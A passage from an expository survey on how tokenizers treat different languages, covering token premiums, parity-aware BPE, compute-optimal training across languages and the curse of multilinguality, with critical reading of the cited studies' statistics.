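On the parliamentary speeches, inflection no longer predicted difficulty (the rank correlation was about 0.1). Finnish had become much easier with the better models, and Mielke and colleagues suspect that a few such outliers had produced the earlier result. Lithuanian, with its 152 distinctions, and English were now among the easiest languages. German and Hungarian were the hardest.

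They tested many other grammatical features, such as word order, and none predicted difficulty. Two simple counts did, but each worked for only one type of model. For models that used BPE tokens, the best predictor on the Bibles was the number of different words in the training text, with a correlation of 0.74. For models that predicted single characters, the number of different words had no effect, but languages with longer texts were harder.

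Difficulty depends heavily on the units that the model processes, which suggests that it doesn't come mainly from the languages themselves. The vocabulary effect probably comes from a lack of data. Each Bible has only about 700,000 words, so in a language with many word forms, most forms appear too rarely for a model to learn them. However, in the parliamentary data, languages with more inflection also have larger vocabularies, so Mielke and colleagues allow that the 2018 claim may still hold.

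The differences in difficulty were also small. The standard deviation across the 106 Bibles corresponds to only 6% to 8% of a text's surprisal. Some of this variation comes from the translators, because different German Bibles varied by about 5%. By comparison, the token premiums of GPT-4's tokenizer run from about 1.5 to 15. However, the models were small and trained on little data, so they may have missed regularities that a modern model would use, and missed more of them in some languages than in others.

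Researchers still disagree about whether word structure makes some languages harder for models to learn. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, compared languages like Turkish, which build long words out of many endings, with languages like English. Models did worse on the first group, but the gap shrank most when each language got training text in proportion to its byte premium. Arnett and Bergen concluded that word structure does not make any language harder to learn.

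Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that the comparison used average surprisal per token from models with different tokenizers and on different texts. The remaining gap was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.077), but that doesn't show that the gap is gone.

### The claim that Chinese saves tokens

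Chinese needs only about a third as many characters as English, but Serval's lowest token premium for Chinese is 0.95, a saving of 5%. A popular claim on social media holds that writing to a model in Chinese can save up to 40% of tokens because Chinese is a denser language. A saving that large would require a premium of 0.6. One video making the claim has over 2.6 million views.

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding*. They gave three models 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, with the descriptions in English or in Chinese. They report that Chinese needed more tokens with two of the models and slightly fewer with the third, and that all three solved fewer tasks in Chinese.

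| | Completed runs, English | Completed runs, Chinese | English runs ÷ Chinese runs | Reported tokens per run, Chinese ÷ English | Solved, English | Solved, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 50 | 39 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 66.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50 | 46 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 36.0% | 26.1% |
| GLM-5 | 48 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 64.6% | 55.1% |

The reported token ratios are identical to the ratios of completed runs, which can't be a coincidence. For every model, multiplying tokens per run by the number of runs gives the same total in both languages, to within rounding, for both prompt and output tokens. MiniMax-2.7, for example, has a total of 14.94 million prompt tokens in each language. It looks as if Ren and colleagues had one combined total per model, split it equally between the languages and then divided by the number of runs. If so, the ratios don't show whether Chinese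 uses more tokens.

The lower success rates in Chinese are weak evidence too. With about 50 tasks per language, each gap has a standard error of roughly ten percentage points, and none of the three gaps exceeds that. Eleven of MiniMax-2.7's Chinese runs are missing from its score. If all eleven counted as failures, its Chinese success rate would drop from 61.5% to 48%.

In a smaller but more useful test in the same paper, Ren and colleagues counted tokens in 23 of the task descriptions in both languages. The Chinese version needed 0.92 times as many tokens as the English with a tokenizer from the Chinese GLM family, 1.03 times with Qwen2's, 1.06 times with Mistral's and 1.15 times with GPT-4's. Much of the text was program code, which stays the same in translation. The GLM figures imply that the Chinese descriptions had about 74% as many characters as the English ones, far more than the usual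 third, so the ratios are a weaker guide to ordinary prose. Still, the only saving was 8%, with a tokenizer trained on a lot of Chinese.

### From information per message to information per token

For any language L,

information per token in L ÷ information per token in English = (information per message in L ÷ information per message in English) ÷ token premium.

If messages carry equal information, the right-hand side is one divided by the premium. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose instead that the message carried 28% more information than in English, the largest gap that Cotterell and colleagues measured:

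| | Token premium | Relative information per token, equal messages | Same, 28% more information than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, GPT-4 | 4.78 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Hindi, GPT-4o | 1.57 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| French, GPT-4o | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

With GPT-4's tokenizer, a Hindi token carries only about a quarter as much information as an English one under either assumption. For French, the extra information would explain most of the premium. So the inference is reliable only when the premium is high.

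Imperfect translation is one source of error. A translator may explain a reference that foreign readers wouldn't know, or leave something out. Even faithful versions can differ in surprisal. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compared English sentences with several German versions of each, including deliberately free paraphrases. In 47% of cases, the choice of German version determined which language had the lower surprisal.

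Much of this noise averages out over a longer text. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two independent German translations and no paraphrases. English had a lower total than either translation, and the ranking became stable at around 500 sentences. FLORES-200 and NTREX-128, the collections used to calculate most of the token premiums, each have well over 500 sentences.

Averaging doesn't remove differences that come from grammar, because they recur in every sentence. English speakers have to show whether a noun is singular or plural. Turkish speakers have to choose between verb endings that separate what they witnessed from what they only heard about, a distinction English speakers can leave out. The Turkish ending adds one bit per verb if both choices are equally likely given the rest of the text, but almost nothing if the context makes one of them nearly certain. Counting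 endings therefore can't show how much extra information a language forces its speakers to include.

The hardest problem is that every surprisal value depends on the model used to calculate it. *Apples to Apples?* shows this with BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training mix is public. Of the four languages tested, Russian had the lowest surprisal per token, although BLOOM's training data contained very little Russian. The tokenizer broke the Russian text into many small pieces, so the total surprisal was divided among more tokens. When the languages were ranked by total surprisal instead, the order matched how much of each was in the training data.

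This makes total surprisal the better measure of how well a model has learned a language, but a poor measure of the information in the language. A Hindi text may have a higher total than its English original only because the model was trained on less Hindi. Mielke and colleagues avoid this bias by training separate models on equal content. But a better model can still change the ranking, as the change in Finnish between 2018 and 2019 shows.

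## Experiments that change the tokenizer

Token counts from released tokenizers can't show why premiums arise, because a company chooses the training text, vocabulary size and splitting rules together. Training a tokenizer takes far less computing than training a model, so researchers can build thousands and change one choice at a time. Testing whether a fairer tokenizer also produces a better model takes much more computing, because researchers have to train a model with each tokenizer.

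### Why premiums arise

Arnett and colleagues found large differences between languages even when each language had its own tokenizer and an equal amount of text, so the obvious explanation, that tokenizers learn mostly from English, doesn't fully account for them. They trained about 7,000 such tokenizers for 97 languages, with 300 megabytes of text per language and the same set of vocabulary sizes, and tested each one on its own language's version of FLORES-200.

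The differences remained at every vocabulary size. BPE produced somewhat smaller differences between languages than Unigram, a method that starts with a large vocabulary and removes tokens. Training the tokenizer on more text in languages with a high byte premium had no detectable effect. So a language can have a high token count even when it doesn't share a vocabulary with English.

Arnett and colleagues then looked for features associated with a high token count. The best predictor was the overlap between a tokenizer's training text and the test text, which accounted for 24% of the variation between languages. Average token length accounted for 17%, and the share of spaces in the text for 16%. Together, the three accounted for only 30%.

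The overlap between training and test text might matter only because some languages had poor training text. To test this, researchers trained new tokenizers for seven languages with very high token counts, using text that had an English translation. Token counts fell by about 1%, and the researchers concluded that similarity between training and test text doesn't explain the token premiums. However, the new text did not clearly increase the measured overlap (p = 0.12), which weakens the test.

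Spaces affect token counts more directly, because most tokenizers cut text at every space before BPE starts, and BPE can't merge across the cuts. These tokenizers can never make "New York" one token, and they give a text at least as many tokens as it has space-separated words. Languages differ in how many spaces they use for the same content. For instance, Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, even within a word.

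When languages share a tokenizer, the amount of training text in each language does matter. Serval's experiment used tokenizers with 50,000 tokens, each trained on 48 million bytes of English and French parliamentary speeches. Making a quarter of that text French cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the French share to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. The premium fell to about 1.10, but more than half of that drop came from the higher English count.

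Only two languages share the vocabulary in that experiment, whereas a commercial tokenizer has to cover many languages and program code. Serval's own French tokenizer gives an idea of how favoring one language affects the others. Its vocabulary is the same size as that of Mistral's Tekken. It uses 12.9% fewer tokens than Tekken for French news, but 30% more for Spanish, 38% more for German and 2.1 times as many for Chinese.

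### Parity-aware BPE

Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole training text, regardless of language. Before each merge, the algorithm in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens that each language needs for a small parallel text. It then merges the most frequent pair in the training text of whichever language needs the most tokens.

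This example uses the earlier toy corpus ("low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times) and adds the Russian word новейший ("newest") once. The parallel text is just "newest" and новейший. The tokenizer starts from letters, and English goes first when the counts are equal.

| Merge | Language chosen | Pair | Tokens in "newest" | Tokens in новейший |
|---|---|---|---|---|
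| Start | | | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | Russian | н + о | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | Russian | но + в | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | English (tie) | e + s | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | Russian | нов + е | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | English (tie) | es + t | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | Russian | нове + й | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary BPE would use all six merges on English, where each merged pair occurs at least six times, and leave "newest" with two tokens and новейший with eight. Equalizing the languages raises the token count of the English training words from 35 to 61. The increase is much smaller in a real tokenizer, because it makes over 100,000 merges and the English pairs it drops are rare and near the end of the list.

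Foroutan and colleagues trained tokenizers with 128,000 tokens on 30 languages, using more text for the languages that had more. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

Gini = Σ |cᵢ − cⱼ| ÷ (2n²μ).

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens that language i needs for the parallel text, n is the number of languages and μ is the average count. The sum runs over all pairs of languages, in both orders. If every language needs the same number of tokens, the result is 0. In the toy example, ordinary BPE's counts of 2 and 8 give 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3.

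| Tokenizer | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BPE | 0.064 |
| Parity-aware | 0.011 |
| First half of the merges ordinary, second half parity-aware | 0.018 |
| Parity-aware, but comparing languages by bytes per token | 0.059 |

The parity-aware tokenizer compressed the text only about 1% less overall. The half-and-half version is for developers who also need to cover material that has no translations to compare, such as program code.

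The last row shows why the parallel text matters. Measured in bytes per token, the Russian word in the toy example starts with a better score because each of its letters takes two bytes. An algorithm that compared languages this way would help English first.

Even ordinary BPE was fairly equal across languages in this experiment, because its training text included all 30. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work for languages with very little text, which have the highest premiums.

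### Vocabulary sizes and tokens longer than a word

Another remedy is to give some languages more vocabulary than others. Making the vocabulary larger for every language doesn't help much. When Arnett and colleagues compared their smallest and largest vocabularies, the larger one gave lower counts, but the spread between languages was not significantly different. They then fitted a curve for each language in which the token count falls as a power of the vocabulary size V:

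tokens ≈ a × V⁻ᵇ.

They used each curve to find the vocabulary size at which that language would reach a common target, and trained a tokenizer of that size. A small difference in token count can require a large difference in vocabulary size. If b were 0.1, for example, doubling the vocabulary would cut the count by only 7%, and a language 15% above the target would need a vocabulary four times as large.

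The variance between languages was 85% lower with these sizes than with equal sizes. The exact figure is doubtful because the statistical test compares 81 of the new tokenizers with 388 of the old ones. The old group has four tokenizers per language, and pooling different kinds of tokenizer could inflate its variance.

Each of these tokenizers covers one language. Petrov and colleagues suggested combining single-language tokenizers into a shared one. The results imply that this would even out the premiums only if the languages contributed different numbers of tokens. A larger shared vocabulary also makes the model bigger, since the model stores a list of numbers for every token.

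Letting tokens span several words can reduce the effect of spaces. SuperBPE first learns ordinary merges within words, then allows merges across spaces, so that a phrase like "of the" can become one token. Arnett and colleagues were, as far as they know, the first to try this outside English. At every vocabulary size they tried, the SuperBPE tokenizers produced fewer tokens on average, with less variation between languages.

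These changes remove only part of the premium. The share of spaces still predicted a language's token count at all but one vocabulary size. Text length and bytes per character also still had an effect, so some of the premium comes from how languages are written and how UTF-8 encodes their characters.

### Changing the tokenizer of a finished model

A developer can't simply give a trained model a new tokenizer. The model has learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and a new token doesn't have one. Churchill and Skiena tried to supply the missing embeddings without further training. They tested 12 languages on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They added a token for each character that the tokenizer would otherwise split. The simplest method, taking the mean of the embeddings of the character's pieces, worked best on average.

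To check whether the model still processed the text the same way, Churchill and Skiena compared its final internal states with the old and new tokens. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two states point in the same direction. It averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.62 for Amharic to 0.98 for Traditional Chinese. As they acknowledge, these numbers mean little on their own, because a model that gave every sentence nearly the same state would also score close to 1. They did not test the model on any task.

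They also did not report the resulting premiums, but Shan's can be roughly estimated. The Shan version of FLORES-200 has 1.42 times as many characters as the English, and an English token holds about 4.5 characters. With one token per character, Shan's premium would be about 1.42 × 4.5 = 6.4. That is less than half the current 15.13 with Llama 3's tokenizer, but still very high. Lowering it further would require tokens that hold several characters.

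Longer tokens may bring only a small gain. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Serval describes this as a simple implementation, so a more careful one might lower the premium further.

### Models that group bytes

Some newer designs have no fixed vocabulary and instead combine bytes into groups as they process the text. In one, MAGNET, a separate component for each script predicts where to divide the text, and the model pools the bytes between two divisions into a single unit. Arnett and colleagues describe the result as more equitable across languages.

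The Byte Latent Transformer, which Churchill and Skiena describe, groups bytes using a small model that predicts each next byte, and starts a new group wherever that model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This should offset some of the extra bytes that UTF-8 uses for Hindi, because the predictable first byte of a Hindi letter would rarely start a new group. But if the small model was trained on little text in a language, it will be uncertain more often and divide the text into more groups. Foroutan and colleagues noted in 2025 that no one had yet studied how equal such groups are across languages.

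### Whether better tokenization makes better models

Encoding the same text in fewer tokens reduces computation, but it doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. To test whether it does, researchers train several models that differ only in the tokenizer.

Foroutan and colleagues did this with three 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. One used ordinary BPE and two used versions of the half-and-half tokenizer. On 13 multilingual benchmarks covering 22 languages, the simpler half-and-half version raised accuracy in 14 languages and lowered it in six. The median change was 0.19 percentage points, and every change was smaller than its standard error.

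These tests could easily miss a real difference, because in some languages the models scored about what guessing would give. The model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95% in Bengali, where guessing would give 25%, and 31.32% in Tamil, where guessing would give 31.25%. The results still make a large loss of accuracy unlikely, at least in the languages where the models clearly did better than guessing.

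*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) used bits per byte, a more sensitive measure, and found signs that making tokenization more equal across languages worsens prediction. Meister, who also co-wrote the parity-aware paper, trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizers and kept everything else the same. The parity-aware tokenizer highlighted in the results was the most equal across languages, but its prediction error was among the highest of the BPE tokenizers trained on the same mix of text.

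Meister suggests, without having tested it, that the tokens reserved for smaller languages appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them well. This would fit the earlier result, because Foroutan and colleagues had increased the share of smaller languages in their training text. If the explanation is right, a fair tokenizer works best when the training text is also more balanced.

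The same experiment gives weaker evidence about which properties of a tokenizer matter. Across 29 of the tokenizers, those that used their vocabulary more evenly had lower prediction error on the languages in the training text (a rank correlation of −0.80), and so did those that compressed text more (−0.51). Inequality between languages had no clear relationship with error on those languages (0.18). The models differ only in their tokenizers, so the tokenizers must cause the differences in error, apart from random variation in training. But tokenizers differ in many ways at once, and these correlations can't isolate the property responsible. For example, tokenizers that split more of the names in program code had higher error on ordinary text, but the two correlations that showed this fell from above 0.5 to −0.03 and 0.17 among ordinary BPE tokenizers.

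*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and GPT-4o, by training a model of about a billion parameters with each. The models learned English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The paper measured how much their accuracy dropped when simple questions contained typing errors, missing accents or unusual spellings. The average drop ranged from 17% to 27%, and neither compression nor equality between languages explained the differences. The model with the smallest drop used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens learned only from English, but it was less accurate on questions without these changes.

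All 14 models trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the single-byte tokenizer and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on clean questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. Having less text is one way a high premium could make a model worse in a language, because a fixed number of training tokens then contains less text in that language.

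### Languages that a model learns late

The clearest gains are in languages that a model learns after pretraining. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of two sizes on mostly English text, using six tokenizers. The choice of tokenizer made little difference on English multiple-choice questions, and the tokenizers' ranking at the small size did not reliably predict their ranking at the large one. English summaries were also similar, except that the larger model did noticeably worse with GPT-4's tokenizer.

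They then trained the models further to translate between English and four languages: Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. Here the differences were larger and mostly the same at both sizes. The scores below estimate translation errors, so lower is better.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Error, smaller model | Error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
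| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 |

Aya 23's tokenizer was designed for 23 languages, and the smaller model that used it translated better than the larger model with GPT-2's tokenizer. Lotz and colleagues describe the smaller models as having 350 million parameters, but this one had 566 million because of its large vocabulary, which gave it an advantage over the other small models. Neither size nor wide language coverage can fully explain the ranking, because Phi-3-mini's tokenizer, which was designed mainly for English, came second with the smallest vocabulary and the fewest parameters.

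Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2025), in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, tested language coverage more directly. They pretrained 3.3-billion-parameter models on languages from one region, using either a tokenizer for that region or one that covered 62 languages. They then continued training the models on all the languages. Another language model judged the models' answers against reference answers, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won in the languages added later.

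| Main languages in pretraining | Regional tokenizer | 62-language tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| European | 17.6 | 37.4 |
| Asian | 11.7 | 29.5 |
| Middle Eastern and Indic | 22.8 | 41.8 |

With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the two tokenizers were within half a point of each other in the languages that the models had learned from the start. With 100,000 or 175,000, the broader tokenizer did worse in those languages.

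The comparison in the table isn't completely fair, because the models with the 62-language tokenizer also got 5% of their pretraining text in the later languages. When Abagyan and colleagues removed that text from the European model, its advantage shrank from about 20 points to 12.8, so the tokenizer accounts for most of the gain but not all.

They also tried replacing the regional tokenizer after pretraining, before the continued training. With random embeddings for the new tokens, the European model won only 2.2% of comparisons in the later languages. Initializing the new tokens with an average of existing embeddings raised this to 30.4%, compared with 17.6% for the unchanged tokenizer and 37.4% for the broad tokenizer used from the start. A late change can therefore recover much of the benefit if the developer can train the model further.

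The benefit was much smaller for languages that neither tokenizer had covered. In seven such languages, including Sinhala and Kazakh, the broader tokenizer raised scores by an average of two points.

### Correlations among released models

Comparisons of released models often show a stronger link between tokenization and accuracy than the controlled experiments do. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared tokenizer measures with published benchmark scores. No measure predicted the English scores of 22 models once Chiu corrected for the number of comparisons, but several predicted the scores of seven models in 11 languages.

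The strongest predictor was the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole. An increase of one standard deviation went with a score 5.7 points higher, after allowing for model size and other differences between models. (Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, which makes this measure hard to interpret for them, but the link remained without them.)

A developer who collects more Hindi text usually trains both the tokenizer and the model on it. The extra text lowers Hindi's token count and also teaches the model more Hindi, so token count and accuracy improve together even if the tokenizer has no effect on accuracy. Chiu acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and partly confounded with the training data.

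To avoid this problem, Chiu compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, which share a tokenizer and a mix of training text. Languages with more whole-word tokens gained more from a larger model. English gained 34.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while Hindi gained 25.8. The correlation between whole-word tokens and these gains was 0.91 across languages, and 0.78 after adjusting for the number of Wikipedia articles in each language.

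Chiu's study compares languages within one family of models without changing the tokenizer, though Chiu calls it a controlled experiment. The languages also differ in how much training text they had. Wikipedia is only a rough guide to that amount, because the models were also trained on other web pages and program code. The steeper improvement in English could therefore come from its larger share of the training text, its whole-word tokens or both.

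## Training experiments that compare languages at equal compute

If a tokenizer splits Hindi into many small tokens, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a smaller model than an English-language competitor with the same compute, use less text, or both. How much worse the Hindi model turns out depends on how well the developer balances model size against the amount of text, so a fair comparison gives each language the same compute and finds the best model size for each. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this for six languages, for a study in which they trained 988 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

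### Finding the best use of a fixed budget

An ordinary tokenizer produces tokens with a fixed average length. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied this length using the Byte Latent Transformer, the byte-grouping design from the previous section, which treats each group of bytes as a token. Adjusting its uncertainty threshold makes the groups longer or shorter without changing the vocabulary. The researchers tested averages of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bytes per token.

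Once the compute, the model size and the token length are fixed, so is the amount of text:

bytes of text ≈ compute × bytes per token ÷ (6 × parameters).

At four bytes per token, a compute budget of 10²⁰ FLOP can train a model with a billion parameters on about 67 billion bytes of text, or a model half that size on twice as much. Prediction error is lowest at a size in between the extremes, because a very small model can't learn everything in its text and a very large one sees too little text. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each budget, fitted a curve to the models' errors and took its lowest point as the best use of that budget.

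For English, loss was lowest at about 60 bytes of text per parameter, regardless of token length. This changes the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 in the study known as Chinchilla. They used only one kind of tokenizer, so they couldn't tell whether tokens or bytes were the right unit.

To separate the two, Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted the best amount of text as

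bytes of text = B₀ × C^α × T^β,

where C is the compute and T is the number of bytes per token. Combined with the first formula, this makes the best number of bytes per parameter proportional to C^(2α−1) × T^(2β−1). If tokens were the right unit, β would be 1, and tokens twice as long would call for twice as many bytes per parameter. If bytes were the right unit, β would be 0.5, and T would drop out.

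The fitted β was 0.479, with a 95% interval from 0.458 to 0.500. Going from 1 to 12 bytes per token therefore multiplies the best number of bytes per parameter by 12^(−0.042), or 0.90, whereas the token rule predicts a factor of 12. Another 320 models with ordinary tokenizers gave a similar β of 0.446, with a wider interval.

A developer who follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter in Hindi can end up training too large a model on too little text. GPT-4's tokenizer averages only about 2.4 bytes per Hindi token, so the rule gives about 49 bytes per parameter. The best ratio Limisiewicz and colleagues found for Hindi was 95.5 bytes per parameter.

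### Six languages and padded English

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate sets of models on web text in English, French, Vietnamese, Arabic, Russian and Hindi. They trained each model with 10²⁰ FLOP and looked for the best model size and token length in each language. As a control, they repeated the experiment on the English text padded with dummy bytes, which gave it a byte premium of 2.

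Multiplying bits per byte by the byte premium puts the languages on the same scale. A passage that takes 1,000 bytes in English takes about 2,600 in Hindi. At 0.337 bits per byte, the Hindi version has a total error of 876 bits, compared with 960 bits for the English. The table shows the result for each language as bits of error per byte of the English version. The last column uses the formula from the first section to calculate the token premium each language would have if it and English both had their best token length.

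| | Byte premium | Bits per byte | Bits per byte × byte premium | Best bytes per token | Resulting token premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 | 0.96 | 3.71 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.2 | 0.795 | 0.95 | 4.16 | 1.07 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 0.602 | 0.84 | 5.11 | 1.02 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 0.564 | 0.90 | 4.58 | 1.30 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 | 0.92 | 5.67 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 | 0.88 | 8.09 | 1.19 |
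| English, padded | 2.0 | 0.492 | 0.98 | 6.97 | 1.06 |

Bits per byte differ almost threefold across the languages, but after the conversion every language is within about 12% of English. So when the tokenization suits each language, models trained with equal compute predict the same content about equally well. These results give no sign that the other five languages need more compute than English, since their totals are all slightly lower.

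Small differences in prediction error can correspond to large differences in compute, because error falls very slowly as compute grows. In the same study, twenty times as much compute lowered the English error only from 0.96 to 0.85. At that rate, English would need about eight times the compute to reach Hindi's 0.88.

The totals are too uncertain to rank the languages or to show that Hindi is eight times easier to learn. The byte premiums come from translated sentences, but the models were predicting ordinary web pages, with different content in each language. The premiums are also rounded, and with the 2.37 that Arnett, Chang and Bergen measured for Hindi, its total would be 0.80. The English models were also trained on one collection of web text and tested on another, while the other languages used a single collection for both. This probably makes English look worse than it is.

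Comparing English with padded English avoids most of these problems, because the content is identical. Doubling the bytes with padding raised the total error by 2.5%, about as much as cutting compute by a third would. Some of that increase may come from the set-up, because the models processed 8,192 bytes at a time and padding halved the amount of English in those bytes. An inefficient encoding therefore does some harm, but not much if the tokens are long enough to compensate.

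All of these results come from small models, and the largest current models use well over 10²⁵ FLOP in training, at least 100,000 times as much. The comparison also measures only prediction error, and a model that predicts Hindi text well may still be bad at answering questions in Hindi.

The last column of the table provides a benchmark for real tokenizers. At the best token lengths, no language needs more than about 1.3 times as many tokens as English. Hindi needs 1.19 times as many, compared with 4.78 times with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 times with GPT-4o's.

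Limisiewicz and colleagues compared the best token lengths with those of three widely used tokenizers, from Llama 3, Qwen3 and the European model EuroLLM. These split Hindi and Vietnamese too finely and English too coarsely. A rough estimate from Serval's token premiums is about 4.5 bytes per Hindi token for Llama 3 and 2.6 for Qwen3, when the best length is about 8. GPT-4o's tokenizer comes close, at about 7.3.

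The mismatch has little effect for English. Limisiewicz and colleagues shortened Llama 3's English tokens from an average of 4.57 bytes to 3.71 by disabling 90% of its vocabulary. This raised the error by 1% at 10²⁰ FLOP and lowered it by 0.15% at the largest budget, 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### What finer tokens cost in training

A tokenizer with most of its vocabulary disabled could do as well as the original, even though it needs 23% more tokens for the same text. The extra tokens can help because a model uses its parameters once for every token, so it does more computation on a sentence that is split into more tokens. A larger model with longer tokens would also do more computation per sentence, by using more parameters for each token.

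In one of the study's comparisons, a model with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte tokens needs about the same computation per byte of text as one with 6.7 billion parameters and eight-byte tokens. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, an English test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and the larger one scored 68.6%. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that finer tokens do so well because of the additional computation per sentence, but they did not test this explanation separately.

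Their published scores make it possible to estimate what finer tokens cost. Limisiewicz and colleagues list the lowest error for each token length at each budget, and interpolating between budgets gives the amount of compute at which the longer tokens would have reached the same error. All of these figures are for English:

| Change | Tokens for the same text | Compute for the same error, at 10²⁰ FLOP | Same, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
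|---|---|---|---|
| Byte groups: 4 bytes to 2 | 2× | 1.2× | 1.03× |
| Byte groups: 4 bytes to 1 | 4× | 2.7× | 2.3× |
| Ordinary tokenizer: 4.57 bytes to 3.71 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 0.96× |
| Ordinary tokenizer: 4.57 bytes to single characters | 4.5× | 8.3× | 6.1× |

With byte groups, doubling the number of tokens requires only 3% more compute at the larger budget. The increase is small because the developer can also change the model's size and the amount of training text. According to the fitted formulas, when tokens are half as long, the best model is about 30% smaller and is trained on about 28% less text.

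With an ordinary tokenizer, using single characters as tokens takes even more compute than the extra tokens alone would require. This is probably in part because the model has to score all 148,000 characters in its vocabulary at every step, which the byte-grouping models avoid.

GPT-4's tokenizer averaged about one Devanagari character per token in Hindi. If Hindi behaves like English, that put it near the last row of the table, where training takes the most compute, and GPT-4o's tokenizer moved it to where token length makes little difference. This is an inference from the English results, because Limisiewicz and colleagues did not train Hindi models with ordinary tokenizers. By the same inference, languages such as Shan, which still have very high token premiums, would be near the last row today.

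The best token length also fell as the compute budget grew. For the byte-grouping models, it fell from 3.69 bytes at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.33 bytes at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. It fell faster for ordinary tokenizers, but that trend can't continue as far as 10²⁵ FLOP, where the fitted formula gives an impossible best length of less than one byte per token.

An earlier study by Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models should have larger vocabularies and therefore longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the compute the vocabulary itself uses. In Tao's experiments, longer tokens always required a larger vocabulary, which takes up much of a small model's compute but little of a large one's. Longer tokens would therefore look better as models grew, even if the length itself had no benefit.

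### The curse of multilinguality

The models discussed so far were each trained on one language, but companies usually train one model on many. Adding languages can make a model worse at the ones it already handles, because all the languages share its parameters. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality*.

Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained models on all six of their languages together, with the same total of 10²⁰ FLOP and about the same amount of content in each language. The error was 15% to 20% higher than in the single-language models, mostly because each language got much less text.

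English made up about a tenth of the six-language model's bytes, and its error was 1.101. An English-only model with a tenth of the compute had an error of 1.103. Apart from taking up most of the compute budget, the other five languages seem to have had little effect on English.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect on a much larger scale. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and their training data covered more than 400 languages. To study the curse, they varied the number of languages from 1 to 50 and fitted the error in each language as

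error = E + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens per language. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. The α and β are not the ones in the earlier formula.

The fitted φ was 0.11, so a model with more languages needs more parameters. The fitted ψ was −0.04, so it needs slightly less text per language, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

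From these numbers, Longpre and colleagues calculated how much a developer has to add to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. The model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total. Each language then gets 32% fewer tokens than before, and the compute grows by a factor of

1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84.

Training four separate models, each with the original number of languages, would take four times the compute. By this estimate, transfer almost exactly offsets the compute added by the extra parameters, and sharing one model saves only about 4% of the training compute. The shared model is also 40% larger, so it costs more to run in every language.

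### Which languages help each other

An average like this hides large differences between pairs of languages. Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts, and counted how many tokens they needed to predict one of the languages as well as a single-language model did after 42 billion tokens. The score for each pair is

transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the two-language model ÷ tokens for the single-language model).

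The score is 0 if the second language has no effect. In that case, the two-language model needs twice as many tokens, because only half of them are in the language of interest. A positive score means the second language helped.

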